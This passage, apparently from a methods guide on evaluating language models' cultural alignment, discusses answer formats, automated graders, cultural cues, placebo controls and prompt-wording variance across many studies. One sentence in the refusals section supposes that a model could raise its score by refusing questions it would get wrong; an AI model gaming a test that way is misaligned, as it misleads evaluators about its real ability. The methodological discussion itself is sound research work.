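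A grader can also be reliable on one criterion and nearly useless on another. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. A native-speaking linguist marked the free answers from 0 to 2 on several criteria, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then marked 1,238 of the same answers. The two gave the same mark for linguistic quality 90.9% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. Kappa was below 0.12 for whether the content was true to Igbo culture, because Gemini was far too generous. Its generosity is unsurprising, since only 26% of its own answers to these questions were fully correct.

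Their third comparison shows why correlation alone is not enough to validate an automated grader. On whether an answer suited the situation, the human and automated marks had a rank correlation of 0.88, so the two sets of marks put the answers in nearly the same order. But the marks matched only 22% of the time, and Gemini's were 0.79 points higher on average.

Adding more graders helps only if each one adds information. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, used a jury of two American and two Chinese models to rate free answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. The researchers weighted the models' ratings to match human ratings of 144 answers, then tested the formula on another 72. It explained 88% of the variation in the human ratings, with an average error of 0.64 points. The fitted weights were 0.62 for GPT-4, 0.43 for Claude 3 Opus and almost zero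 for the Chinese models, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72B. The Chinese models' ratings may have been reasonable, but they added almost nothing to those of the two American models, which in effect determined the scores.

People sometimes disagree about what a text expresses. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) collected three human annotations for each of 200 free answers, recording which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, the answer contained. Agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.415. They then tested automated graders against the majority label, which hides many two-to-one splits. An evaluator should publish the human agreement next to the automated grader's accuracy, because a grader can't be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to test it.

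### Refusals, hedges and empty replies

In the study by Kabir and colleagues, every answer in the closed formats fitted one of the options. In the two freer formats, about 5% of the answers for Germany and 5 to 7% of those for the United States fitted no option, but all of those for Bangladesh fitted one. Most of the answers that fitted no option were about God or abortion; one, for example, said that a person's relationship with God is a private matter. Kabir and colleagues interpret this as a sign of the individualism of German and American society. To test the idea, they added the Philippines, which is close to Bangladesh on the cultural map, and again found no such answers.

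It is at least as plausible that the model is evasive because developers train models to avoid taking sides on religion and abortion, and that a German or American persona changes this default less than a Bangladeshi one does. Four countries are too few to decide between the two explanations. Asking the same questions without a persona would help, because if the model were just as evasive, its evasiveness with a German persona would be weak evidence about Germany.

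The evaluator also has to decide how to score refusals. Kabir and colleagues labelled them 0 but did not report how they used that label when calculating the scores. If the survey's answer is 6 out of 10, putting 0 into the soft-score formula gives the refusal a score of 0.33. Leaving the item out makes each of the other nine items count for more, and a model could then improve its score by refusing questions it would get wrong. It is safer to report the refusal rate separately and calculate the score both ways.

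Hedged answers are harder to handle because graders do give them a number. If a model replies that abortion "depends on the circumstances", a grader may well choose 5. The reply could be a sincere middle position or a way of avoiding the question. On a ten-point scale, the soft score for a 5 can never fall below 0.44, while a 1 or a 10 can score 0. A model that hedges on everything will therefore seem moderately aligned with every country.

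A model may return an empty reply because it ran out of tokens rather than because it lacks cultural knowledge. In the Igbo study, the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B often used up its token limit before it began its answer, and returned nothing for 60.5% of the multiple-choice prompts. When it did answer, it was right 97% of the time. Uzor and colleagues counted the empty replies as wrong because the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test. They did repeat 5,640 empty items with the larger GPT-OSS 120B, raising the limit from 300 to 4,000 tokens, and got a valid answer to every one. But both models' scores for open-ended questions still come from the first run, where empty replies scored 0, so they may be too low.

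### Are models closer to a country in free text?

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models are more closely aligned with a culture when the format is less constrained. Averaging their World Values Survey results for English prompts over the five models and three countries gives a less clear picture:

| Format | Hard score (%) | Soft score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 43.3 | 66.8 |
| Reversed | 35.3 | 66.3 |
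| Forced open-ended | 37.3 | 68.9 |
| Unconstrained | 40.0 | 70.3 |

The standard closed format produced the most exact matches. It won outright in 6 of the 15 model-country combinations and tied for first in another 5. The unconstrained format had the best soft score, with fewer exact matches but also fewer large misses. One would expect this pattern if GPT-4o often graded hedged answers near the middle of the scale, though the published scores can't confirm that it did.

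The differences are also small. With only ten items, one answer changes a hard score by 10 points, so the 3.3-point gap between the closed and unconstrained formats is a third of one question.

When the models were prompted in the country's own language, the closed format came first in about 20% of comparisons by the hard score and 13.3% by the soft score. These low rates are part of the case for freer formats, but each of the four formats would come first 25% of the time by chance. Out of 15 comparisons, 20% is three wins, and a format with no disadvantage would win three or fewer nearly half the time.

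Some of those results are also unreliable. In the September 2025 version of the paper, all five models have Bengali scores for the reversed, forced and unconstrained formats that are identical to their English scores for the closed, reversed and forced formats, respectively. This looks like a copying error that shifted the columns by one place. The 20% figure partly depends on these scores.

The German prompts provide the best evidence for the claim. When the models answered in German as a man from Berlin, the average soft score rose from 63.4% in the closed format to 79.3% in the unconstrained one, and the closed format scored lowest for every model. The hard score rose only from 34% to 40%. This suggests that an unconstrained format can help, but the evidence covers only one country and ten questions.

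The Hofstede results are weaker than they look. Kabir and colleagues first ranked the six dimensions within each country and compared the model's ranking with the published one. Of the 60 correlations for English prompts, three were significant at the 0.05 level, which is about what chance would produce, although all three came from the freer formats. The ranking itself is also questionable because each dimension's formula includes an unknown constant, and adding 50 to one constant could move its dimension from last place to first.

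The paper then ranks the three countries on each dimension, which avoids the problem with the constants. But three countries can be ordered in only six ways, so a random order is correct one time in six, and even a perfect match can't be significant at the 0.05 level. The paper still marks perfect orders as significant. The two closed formats produced the right order in 7 of 60 cases and the two freer ones in 14 of 60, while chance would give about ten for each pair. The freer formats did especially well on long-term orientation, but on uncertainty avoidance nine of their ten correlations were negative, compared with none for the standard closed format.

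The experiment clearly shows that the format changes a model's answers, but it doesn't establish which format brings them closer to real people's answers. A convincing test of that would need many more items and countries, propositions worded in both directions, and a separate count of hedged answers.

### The same question with and without options

An evaluator can mark answers to questions about customs as right or wrong, which makes formats easier to compare. Uzor and colleagues drew on Igbo community sources to write 296 questions on subjects such as proverbs, funerals and food. One asks what it means when a kola nut breaks into five pieces. Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version, which asks the model to explain the answer in two to four sentences. The linguist marked the open answers to a sample of 59 questions, which the researchers had asked in English, Igbo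 and a mixture of the two.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on everyday life in 33 language-culture pairs. It extends BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark with questions such as when people in a region usually have dinner. At least five local people supplied the answers for each newly added dataset. In the open version, a program looks for an exact match with those answers after allowing for accents and grammatical endings. The wrong options in the multiple-choice version come from other countries.

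Hew, Low and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,326 questions in Malay about Malaysian culture for *MyCulture* and asked each in two formats. Their "open-ended" version removes the list of ready-made combinations, such as "A: I and III", but still lists the statements that the model has to select, match or put in order, so it isn't free text.

| Test | Model | With options (%) | Without options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
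| Uzor and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 87.0 | 2.3 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 92.7 | 59.5 |
| | Qwen3-2 | 89.6 | 52.0 |
| Hew and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67.9 | 38.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 37.2 |

Random guessing explains only a small part of these gaps. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of four options at random, the share of answers it knows is (score − 0.25)/0.75. This correction lowers GPT-4.1's 92.7% to 90.3% and GPT-4o mini's 87.0% to 82.7%. Each gap also has other causes, some of which are unrelated to what the model knows.

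The multiple-choice version of the Igbo test was probably too easy. Llama 3.3 70B got 99% of the questions right in English, yet no model apart from Gemini gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. One question concerns a proverb about sharing within the extended family first. One wrong answer is that people must divide resources into equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject this as implausible without having seen the proverb.

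The open version was also harder because it asked for an explanation, and an answer counted as correct only if it earned full marks for accuracy. Uzor and colleagues used a single grader and acknowledge that they can't separate the models' failures from that person's strictness. The 85-point gap is too large for strictness alone to explain, but its exact size means little.

The averages from the SemEval competition cover different sets of languages and regions, so comparing English questions about a single country is fairer. On these questions, GPT-4.1 still scored higher with answer options than without them, at 84.9% versus 43.4% for Morocco and 90.3% versus 72.0% for Australia.

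Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose exact matching over similarity of meaning because "croissant" and "bread" are similar in meaning but are different answers to a question about breakfast. However, exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. When one team had people regrade its Farsi answers, the score rose by 18 points. An equal correction for GPT-4.1 would reduce its overall gap from 33 points to 15. The top-ranked team used the newer GPT-5.2 and looked up local information for each question, but its average was also 59.5%. This suggests that the matching rule or the answer key may be holding scores down.

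Reusing questions across countries causes its own errors. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Models may also have trained on the original benchmark, which was publicly released in 2024. Two teams had perfect scores for China, so the organisers based their main results on the newly collected datasets.

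In the Malaysian test, all 14 models scored 17 to 43 percentage points lower without ready-made combinations. Guessing matters more here, because a model that has to select the true statements from a list of four has 15 possible answers and a 6.7% chance of guessing correctly. For matching questions, Hew and colleagues put the chance at 0.17%, but it should be 4.2%, because four items can be paired one-to-one in 24 ways.

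The required reply format also affected scores. Two versions of MaLLaM, a Malaysian model, scored about 19% on the open questions when they could reply freely and 38% when they had to use a fixed data format. The fixed format closed nearly half the gap between their open-question and multiple-choice scores. DeepSeek-V3 failed to follow the fixed format, and its score fell from 37% to 3%. An evaluator should read a sample of the replies marked wrong before drawing conclusions about a model's knowledge of Malaysia.

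### Questionnaire values and free-text values

Questions about values have no answer key, but an evaluator can check whether a model expresses the same values in two formats. Chetvergov and colleagues tested this with 35 model configurations and 5,144 situations, mostly moral and practical dilemmas. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs and wrote their own answers. They also filled in a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values.

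Answer format made a substantial difference to the results. When the situations were the same, the median correlation was 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.73 between ratings and choices. The value profiles from the questionnaire and the free answers had a correlation of only 0.037 (n = 14), but this greatly overstates the effect of format, because the questionnaire describes people in general terms while the free answers deal with specific dilemmas.

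In one situation involving divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between responses, it chose a different one regardless of the order in which they were shown. Its own answer was to get a lawyer, make a plan and gather resources. Because these three results differ, a single average would not describe any of them accurately.

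The choice of grader also affects the results. Of the five automated methods that Chetvergov and colleagues compared, one detected no values in 47% of the free answers, while another detected several in 96%. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random grading errors but not a method's general tendency to detect too many values or too few. None of the configurations met the standard the researchers set in advance for claiming that two formats expressed the same values. The study compares models' general values, not their alignment with countries, so it is only indirect evidence about cultural tests.

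An advantage of measuring values with free text is that it avoids habits in the use of rating scales. In the study by Karinshak and colleagues, the Chinese model GLM-4 scored between 5.1 and 6.5 out of 7 on all nine dimensions when the questions were closed. Its score for power distance was 6.4, which suggests strong support for hierarchy, but it fell to 2.2 in free answers to workplace dilemmas. The two sets of questions were different, so format can't account for the whole change. But GLM-4 also had the highest closed-question scores of the four Chinese models on every dimension, and this pattern disappeared in the free answers. Its high scores therefore look more like a habit of choosing one end of the scale than a set of beliefs.

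Cultural details in a text are not good evidence of values either. As Kabir and colleagues recount, Bhatt and Diaz collected more than 370,000 stories and 3.6 million answers from six models for *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024), using prompts that named 193 nationalities. The models changed their vocabulary with the nationality and mentioned culturally relevant objects, but differences between the texts correlated only weakly with differences between countries in value surveys. A story set in Lagos can mention jollof rice and still follow American assumptions about how children should treat their parents.

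### Which format to use

Evaluators should use closed questions to measure how well a model predicts a population's answers, because they can then compare the model's answers with the survey data without a grader.

Short open answers are better than multiple choice for testing whether a model can supply a fact about a culture without help. A multiple-choice score on the same facts shows only that the model can recognise the answer among the options, so it depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are. For grading open answers, local people should list the acceptable variants, and someone should review a sample of the answers that the grading program rejects.

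Testing a model's advice or explanations requires longer free-text answers. *Break the Checkbox* and later work such as *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* favour open-ended tests because they are closer to how people use these systems. The main obstacle is the cost of grading. Uzor and colleagues collected 78,144 multiple-choice responses, which a program could score, but had people grade only 1,415 free-text answers. A sensible compromise is to have at least two people from the culture grade a sample on each criterion, and to use an automated grader for the remaining answers only on the criteria where its marks match theirs.

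## Telling the model which culture is meant

Whatever the answer format, the prompt has to indicate which culture is meant. An explicit cue names a country or a people. With an implicit cue, the model must infer the culture from a language, a personal name or a local detail. The table below shows the same question with each common type of cue, using the example of Japan, where wedding guests usually give money in a special envelope.

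| Cue | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None (neutral) | A colleague has invited me to her wedding. What should I give her? |
| Named country | A colleague has invited me to her wedding. What do guests give in Japan? |
| Persona | You are a person living in Japan. A colleague has invited you to her wedding. What would you give her? |
| User's origin | I am from Japan. A colleague has invited me to her wedding. What should I give her? |
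| Local language | 同僚の結婚式に招待されました。何を贈ればいいですか。 |
| Indirect hints | Haruka from work has invited me to her wedding. I'll take the Hankyu line there. What should I give her? |

These prompts set the model different tasks. When the prompt names the country, the model has to give a fact about Japanese weddings, whereas a persona prompt requires it to imitate somebody. With "I am from Japan", the model has to infer whether the user's origin matters, which it may not if the wedding is in Berlin. A question in Japanese points to Japan fairly reliably, but one in Portuguese could come from Brazil, Portugal or Angola. With the last prompt, the model has to recognise a Japanese name and an Osaka railway before it can use them.

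A prompt can also hint at a culture by describing behaviour. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test built on health questions, lists norms such as a Burmese patient saying "yes" only to show that they are listening. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to word a persona, from a direct "You are a…" to a staged interview.

Evaluators also word the neutral prompt differently. Yao and colleagues tell the model to use its "default judgment without adopting a culture or persona", while Abels and colleagues ask it to answer as a human respondent and mention no country. Everything except the cue should stay the same across conditions. Abels and colleagues changed only the guidance about whom to represent. Yao and colleagues sampled responses to their neutral and country prompts at temperature 1.0, but to their demographic personas at 0.2, so temperature may explain part of any difference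 between those conditions.

### Recognising a user's background and acting on it

Users seldom state their nationality before asking for help, so implicit cues are closer to ordinary use. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested such cues with units of measurement, which countries standardise. They built 4,992 short English conversations in which a user talks to a chatbot about a picture and ends with a question such as "What is the temperature?" For one picture, the chatbot should answer 40 °C to a French user and 104 °F to an American.

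The conversations come in matched sets covering ten countries. Those in each set share a script with two slots. In the neutral version, the slots contain phrases such as "an online platform". In the implicit version, they contain local details, such as the French shop Fnac and a French phone number. The explicit version is the neutral one with "I am from France" added to the first message. Shortened versions stop after the first or second hint, and another contains only the final question.

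Miao and colleagues gave the models two tasks, naming the user's country and answering the user's question. After one hint, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two it was almost always right. Accuracy at choosing the expected unit of measurement started at 30 to 60% without hints and rose much more slowly. When the user stated their country, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2. The prompt had told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, so they were failing to follow an instruction. The hints were clear enough for people, since annotators who had lived in the countries chose the expected unit 91% of the time.

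Pandey, Saha and Choudhury warn in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that generation tasks have more possible outputs, which makes it hard to tell bias from task difficulty. The number of possible outputs doesn't explain the gap here between recognising a culture and producing a suitable answer, because there are far more countries to choose from than units.

The models did much better when Miao and colleagues told them to infer the user's background before answering. Accuracy on units was then at least as high as accuracy on countries, although smaller models still lagged. The models therefore had the necessary knowledge but often didn't apply it unprompted. Evaluating only their outputs can't reveal what inside the models causes this gap.

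The overall accuracy figures should be read with care because most of the ten countries use metric units. By the dataset's counts, a model that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in 74% of conversations. Evaluators should therefore look separately at American users and at prices, where these defaults fail. When given no information about the user, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars.

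### Counting the answers that change

Some questions have no standard answer, such as whether 6 pm is "afternoon" or "evening", or whether a basket holds "some" eggs or "half". For these, Miao and colleagues used a divergence score, which is the share of answers that change when they add the cue:

D = (answers that differ from the neutral version) / (all answers compared)

They calculated it for each country, once with the hints and once with "I am from…". The results for the largest model of three families, in percent, were:

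| Country | Hints: Qwen3-VL 32B | Hints: Gemma 4 31B | Hints: Gemini 3.1 | Stated: Qwen3-VL 32B | Stated: Gemma 4 31B | Stated: Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.1 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| China | 4.5 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| France | 7.6 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| India | 4.5 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Iran | 4.5 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
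| Israel | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Japan | 6.1 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| South Korea | 5.3 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| United Kingdom | 5.3 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| United States | 6.8 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 8.6 |

The scores are low throughout. Hints changed more of Qwen's answers than a stated country did, by more than the margin of error (about 1.5 points for each mean). For Gemma and Gemini, the two effects are too close to distinguish. Hints may change more answers simply because they alter more of the text, since they fill two slots and the chatbot often repeats them.

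Miao and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the model's default is close to the culture in question. They point out that the default of Qwen, a Chinese company's model, is closest to China. The evidence for this is weak, because each country's score is based on only 132 answers and has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. "I am from China" changed two of Qwen's answers, as did "I am from Israel", and "I am from the US" changed five. A low score can also mean that the model ignored the cue.

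A high score is just as ambiguous. When Gemini labelled pictures of clocks, the first hint changed an "evening" to "night" in nine of the ten countries. These changes raise the score, but they all go in the same direction, so they may not reflect differences between cultures. The conversation with one hint is also shorter than the neutral one, which may have caused the change.

A second measure, inter-culture divergence, avoids part of this problem by comparing countries with one another instead of with the neutral version. It is the share of country pairs that receive different answers. Ten countries form 45 pairs, so if nine countries get "night" and one gets "evening", nine pairs differ, or 20%. If all ten had moved to "night", the result would be zero. Divergence generally rose as hints accumulated, and rose further when the models had to infer the user's background first. The measure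 still doesn't show whether the French answer suits French users, because Miao and colleagues collected no human answers to these questions.

### Different cues for the same group

Evaluators often choose one cue and treat the result as a finding about the whole group. Two studies from January 2026 tested this practice on demographic groups, largely in an American context, so their evidence on national cultures is indirect.

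In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They signalled race and gender through first names, earlier conversations or a plain statement, and also signalled race through dialect. They chose requests for which neither race nor gender should affect the advice. For each request, they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues.

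When different types of cue indicated the same racial group, the shifts they caused had an average correlation of 0.66. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and plain statements, but only 0.49 between African American English and the other cues. When the cue type stayed the same and the group changed from Black to White, the correlation was 0.98. Most of the shift therefore came from something the Black and White versions shared, such as an extra line giving the user's name, whatever the name was.

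Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave opposite results about which race received the better outcome, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An evaluator who relied on one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect disagreed most often, but it was also the only cue without a matching White version, because Tonneau and colleagues compared it with standard English.

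The models also recognised some cues far better than others. Asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when they stated their race, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. But a cue can affect a model's advice even if the model doesn't infer race from it. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial disparities in its advice than in any other model's. It was apparently responding to the vocabulary and grammar themselves.

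Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues on seven models, using about 10.5 million responses. Four of the cues were a name or a plain statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written by people or by language models. For each cue, they made 24 comparisons, checking whether results differed significantly between groups by gender, ethnicity and age on each of eight tasks.

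A plain statement in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of the 24 comparisons, while a name in the system prompt produced them in one. Conversations written by people, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, produced them in nine. Only two of those nine comparisons showed exactly the same differences with any other cue. There were just five conversations for each group, and the researchers did not control their topics, so some apparent group differences may come from the topics.

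Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. Tonneau and colleagues report much lower figures because they first subtracted the answer given without a cue. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which agree partly because some questions get a "yes" from nearly every model under any cue. The subtraction removes that agreement, so an evaluator who wants to know whether two cues have the same effect should use it.

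Both teams advise testing several cues, including ones that occur in real conversations. Weeber and colleagues add that plain statements may exaggerate how much a model adapts to its users. Tonneau and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each cue, with the range, instead of a single pooled value. They also recommend checking beforehand how strongly the model associates each cue with the group, how the cue changes the language of the prompt, and what else it implies. A first name, for example, can suggest social class as well as ethnicity. For a test of national culture, researchers can do the first check simply by asking the model where the user comes from, as Miao and colleagues did.

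### Writing in the local language

According to Weeber and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues found that asking a model to take a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that population's than writing in the local language did. This seems surprising, since much of what a model has read about a place may be in the local language.

In a small test, Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to Qwen3-VL 32B. The model could easily name the user's country from the language alone, but it gave 29% of prices in US dollars when it saw only the final question, and 5% when the conversation also contained two local details. As with the other implicit cues, the model recognised the culture more reliably than it adapted to it.

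*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) is a much larger test of language. It used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate each society's average rating.

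With English prompts, the models made the societies look too similar. The standard deviation between societies was only 43 to 49% as large in their estimates as in the survey. They also ranked the societies poorly, with a correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 between estimated and actual ratings for the average scenario. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

Eriksson and colleagues then repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. The correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The local-language prompts restored 22 to 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model, but all four models still understated the differences between societies. For example, a model whose estimates started with 47% of the true variation would end up with 59 to 84%.

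When Eriksson and colleagues tested four societies in each of four languages, the restored variation matched the survey more closely in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a particularly good test because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between them, in English or in Arabic. The prompt's language can't distinguish two countries that share it, and naming the country did not help enough either.

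The researchers also tried leaving out the society's name. Three of the models then gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, which came second for the fourth model. But when the researchers ranked the real survey results by how close they were to these default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th out of 90. The default ratings were therefore closer to the models' estimates for Americans than to Americans' actual answers. Answers to a neutral prompt have cultural leanings of their own, so they serve only as a point of comparison.

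### Placebo controls

Any addition to a prompt can change some answers, even if it has nothing to do with culture. Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving one group a placebo, and *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to cultural cues. The study prompted four models with nine kinds of personal detail. Four were cultural: country, name, favourite food and a word for a relative. The other five were placebos: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number.

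The researchers used 30 versions of each kind of detail, such as 30 countries or 30 house numbers, and worded each version in five ways. They combined these with 50 questions from each of four datasets. Answers were supposed to depend on culture in two of the datasets, one on regional etiquette and one on inferences that differ between India and the United States, but not in the other two, which covered school and college science and everyday morality. For each question, the researchers counted how often the model chose each option across the five wordings, then measured how much those counts varied between the 30 versions. If a model uses cues sensibly, its answers should vary most when a cultural detail accompanies a cultural question, and hardly at all otherwise.

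Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with placebos as with cultural details. Cultural details also affected questions that have nothing to do with culture, changing as many as 15 of Llama's 50 science answers. Mentioning India changed 7 answers, and mentioning biryani changed 14. When asked whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses, Llama answered yes if the prompt mentioned a learner of the programming language Groovy and no if the language was Java.

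Some placebos were not inert, since a disease could plausibly influence an answer about biology, and asking how a learner of Groovy would respond invites the model to role-play. The cultural details also had faults. For instance, the family word for Japan was "qi", the Mandarin reading of the character for "wife". These flaws make the comparison less clear, but they can't explain why house numbers and programming languages affected answers about etiquette.

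The published abstract limits the conclusion to models that are "not sufficiently stable with respect to arbitrary prompting cues". This scope is right because GPT-4 mostly passed and all four models are now old. Current models may be more stable, but the evaluator has to measure this for each one. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude placebo details, such as that they were an annotator living in house number 5. Demographic details affected their ratings of politeness and offensiveness more systematically than placebos did, but some of the shifts from placebos were larger.

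Suppose that "I am from Japan" changes 30% of a model's answers compared with the neutral prompt. Without a placebo, an evaluator might report that the model adapts to Japanese users on nearly a third of questions. But if the placebo "My house number is 14", in the same position, changes 22%, only the remaining 8 points are specific to the cultural cue. Miao and colleagues' divergence score does not subtract a placebo effect, so its values of 2 to 11% are upper limits on the effect of culture.

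Detecting a difference this small takes many questions. With 100 questions in each condition, treated as independent samples, the 95% interval around the 8 points runs from about −4 to 20, so the cue may have had no specific effect. The interval would exclude zero with about 230 questions per condition. Several placebos are better than one, because a single house number might happen to be unusually disruptive or harmless.

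### When a change is an improvement

Even a change specific to the cue may be for the worse. Suppose the evaluator compares the 30 changed answers out of 100 with those of Japanese respondents and finds that 16 moved closer and 14 moved further away. The cue changed the model's answers but brought them hardly any closer to the Japanese ones overall. Reporting the two counts separately shows this, whereas the divergence score adds them together.

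Eriksson and colleagues found a real case of this. Most of their survey participants were students, so they told GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students instead of people in general. Its estimates changed considerably, and for the average scenario the new ones had a correlation of 0.73 with the old. But the correlation with the students' actual ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Where human answers exist, the evaluator can score the replies with and without the cue against the same reference population, then take the difference, as with the distances on the cultural map. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does this for 23 models, comparing the answers they give without a profile with those of every demographic group.

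For some questions, the answer should stay the same when a culture is mentioned. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) added cultural identities and background details to medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 5 to 6 points across the groups, with a statistically reliable drop for Indigenous patients, while the specialised model MedGemma 27B was more stable. In several of the errors reviewed by hand, the model had attributed the symptoms to a diet or lifestyle that it assumed from the patient's culture and had overlooked more important clinical signs.

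## Measuring how far a change of wording moves the result

Two evaluators who choose the same questions, answer format and cultural cue would probably still word the prompt differently. If one wording places a model near Sweden on the cultural map and the other places it near Spain, neither result means much on its own. An evaluator therefore has to run the test with many wordings and measure how far the result moves.

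Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, wrote eight versions of each of 249 World Values Survey questions, with small differences such as the numbering of the questions and the layout of the options. On 56.3% of the questions, the eight versions did not all produce the same answer. Liu and colleagues still averaged the eight scores because, on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the most common option or next to it. This standard is lenient on a four-point scale, where a middle option and its two neighbours make up three of the four possible answers.

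The 56.3% also includes some random variation. Liu and colleagues asked each version once, at a temperature of 1, so some answers would have changed even if they had sent the same prompt again. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking a single sample per prompt mixes this variation with the effect of wording and can make wording look more important than it is. A good design has to measure both the random variation and the effect of wording.

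### Designing the comparison

One version should use the survey's own wording, since that is the wording people answered. The evaluator writes the paraphrases before running the test, to avoid choosing them by their scores. If scores are roughly normally distributed across wordings, someone who tries ten and reports the best will, on average, report a score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

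The paraphrases must ask for the same thing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires them to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. One of his five prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it ran too long and were cut off. Across the other four prompts, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the final score. If he had kept the fifth and marked the cut-off replies wrong, the figure would have been 70%. Evaluators who find a very large wording effect should therefore read the replies before accepting the result.

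Next, the evaluator asks every question in every wording and option order, and runs each combination several times. Ten questions, eight wordings, two orders and three runs come to 480 requests for each model and cultural cue. Repeated runs let the evaluator separate sampling noise from the effect of a particular wording on a particular question. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by language models, also uses three runs, because an analyst with only one can't separate run-to-run noise from the interaction between a particular model, question and grader.

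Using the same set of wordings for every question lets the evaluator see when a wording shifts all the scores together, for example if a friendly system prompt raises each one by half a point. *Brittlebench* (2026) gives each question its own set of altered versions, so its analysis can't separate a shift common to all questions from an effect specific to one question.

A model's answers can stay stable when one part of the prompt varies and still move when another part does. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, gave Hofstede's 24 questions to six models under 54 identities, which combined nine nationalities with different ages and genders. They asked each question ten times per identity. The answers correlated strongly across identities, which suggested stability, but moved when the researchers shuffled the answer options. Keeping the options in one order would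 have hidden this effect, even with 12,960 answers per model. The researchers compared the size of the move with the average distance between the nine real countries' published scores. Shuffling added 1.03 times that distance for Qwen-14B and between 0.23 and 0.68 times for the other five models.

### Separating the sources of variation

The evaluator can divide the variation in scores into four parts. Some questions score higher than others in every wording, and some wordings raise or lower the scores on all questions. A wording may also affect some questions more than others, and repeated answers to the same prompt may differ. The standard tool is a mixed-effects model, which estimates a variance (the square of a standard deviation) for each part.

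These variances show how precise the average score would be under a different design. For one model at one temperature, with N questions, V wordings and R repeats, Messing's formula reduces to

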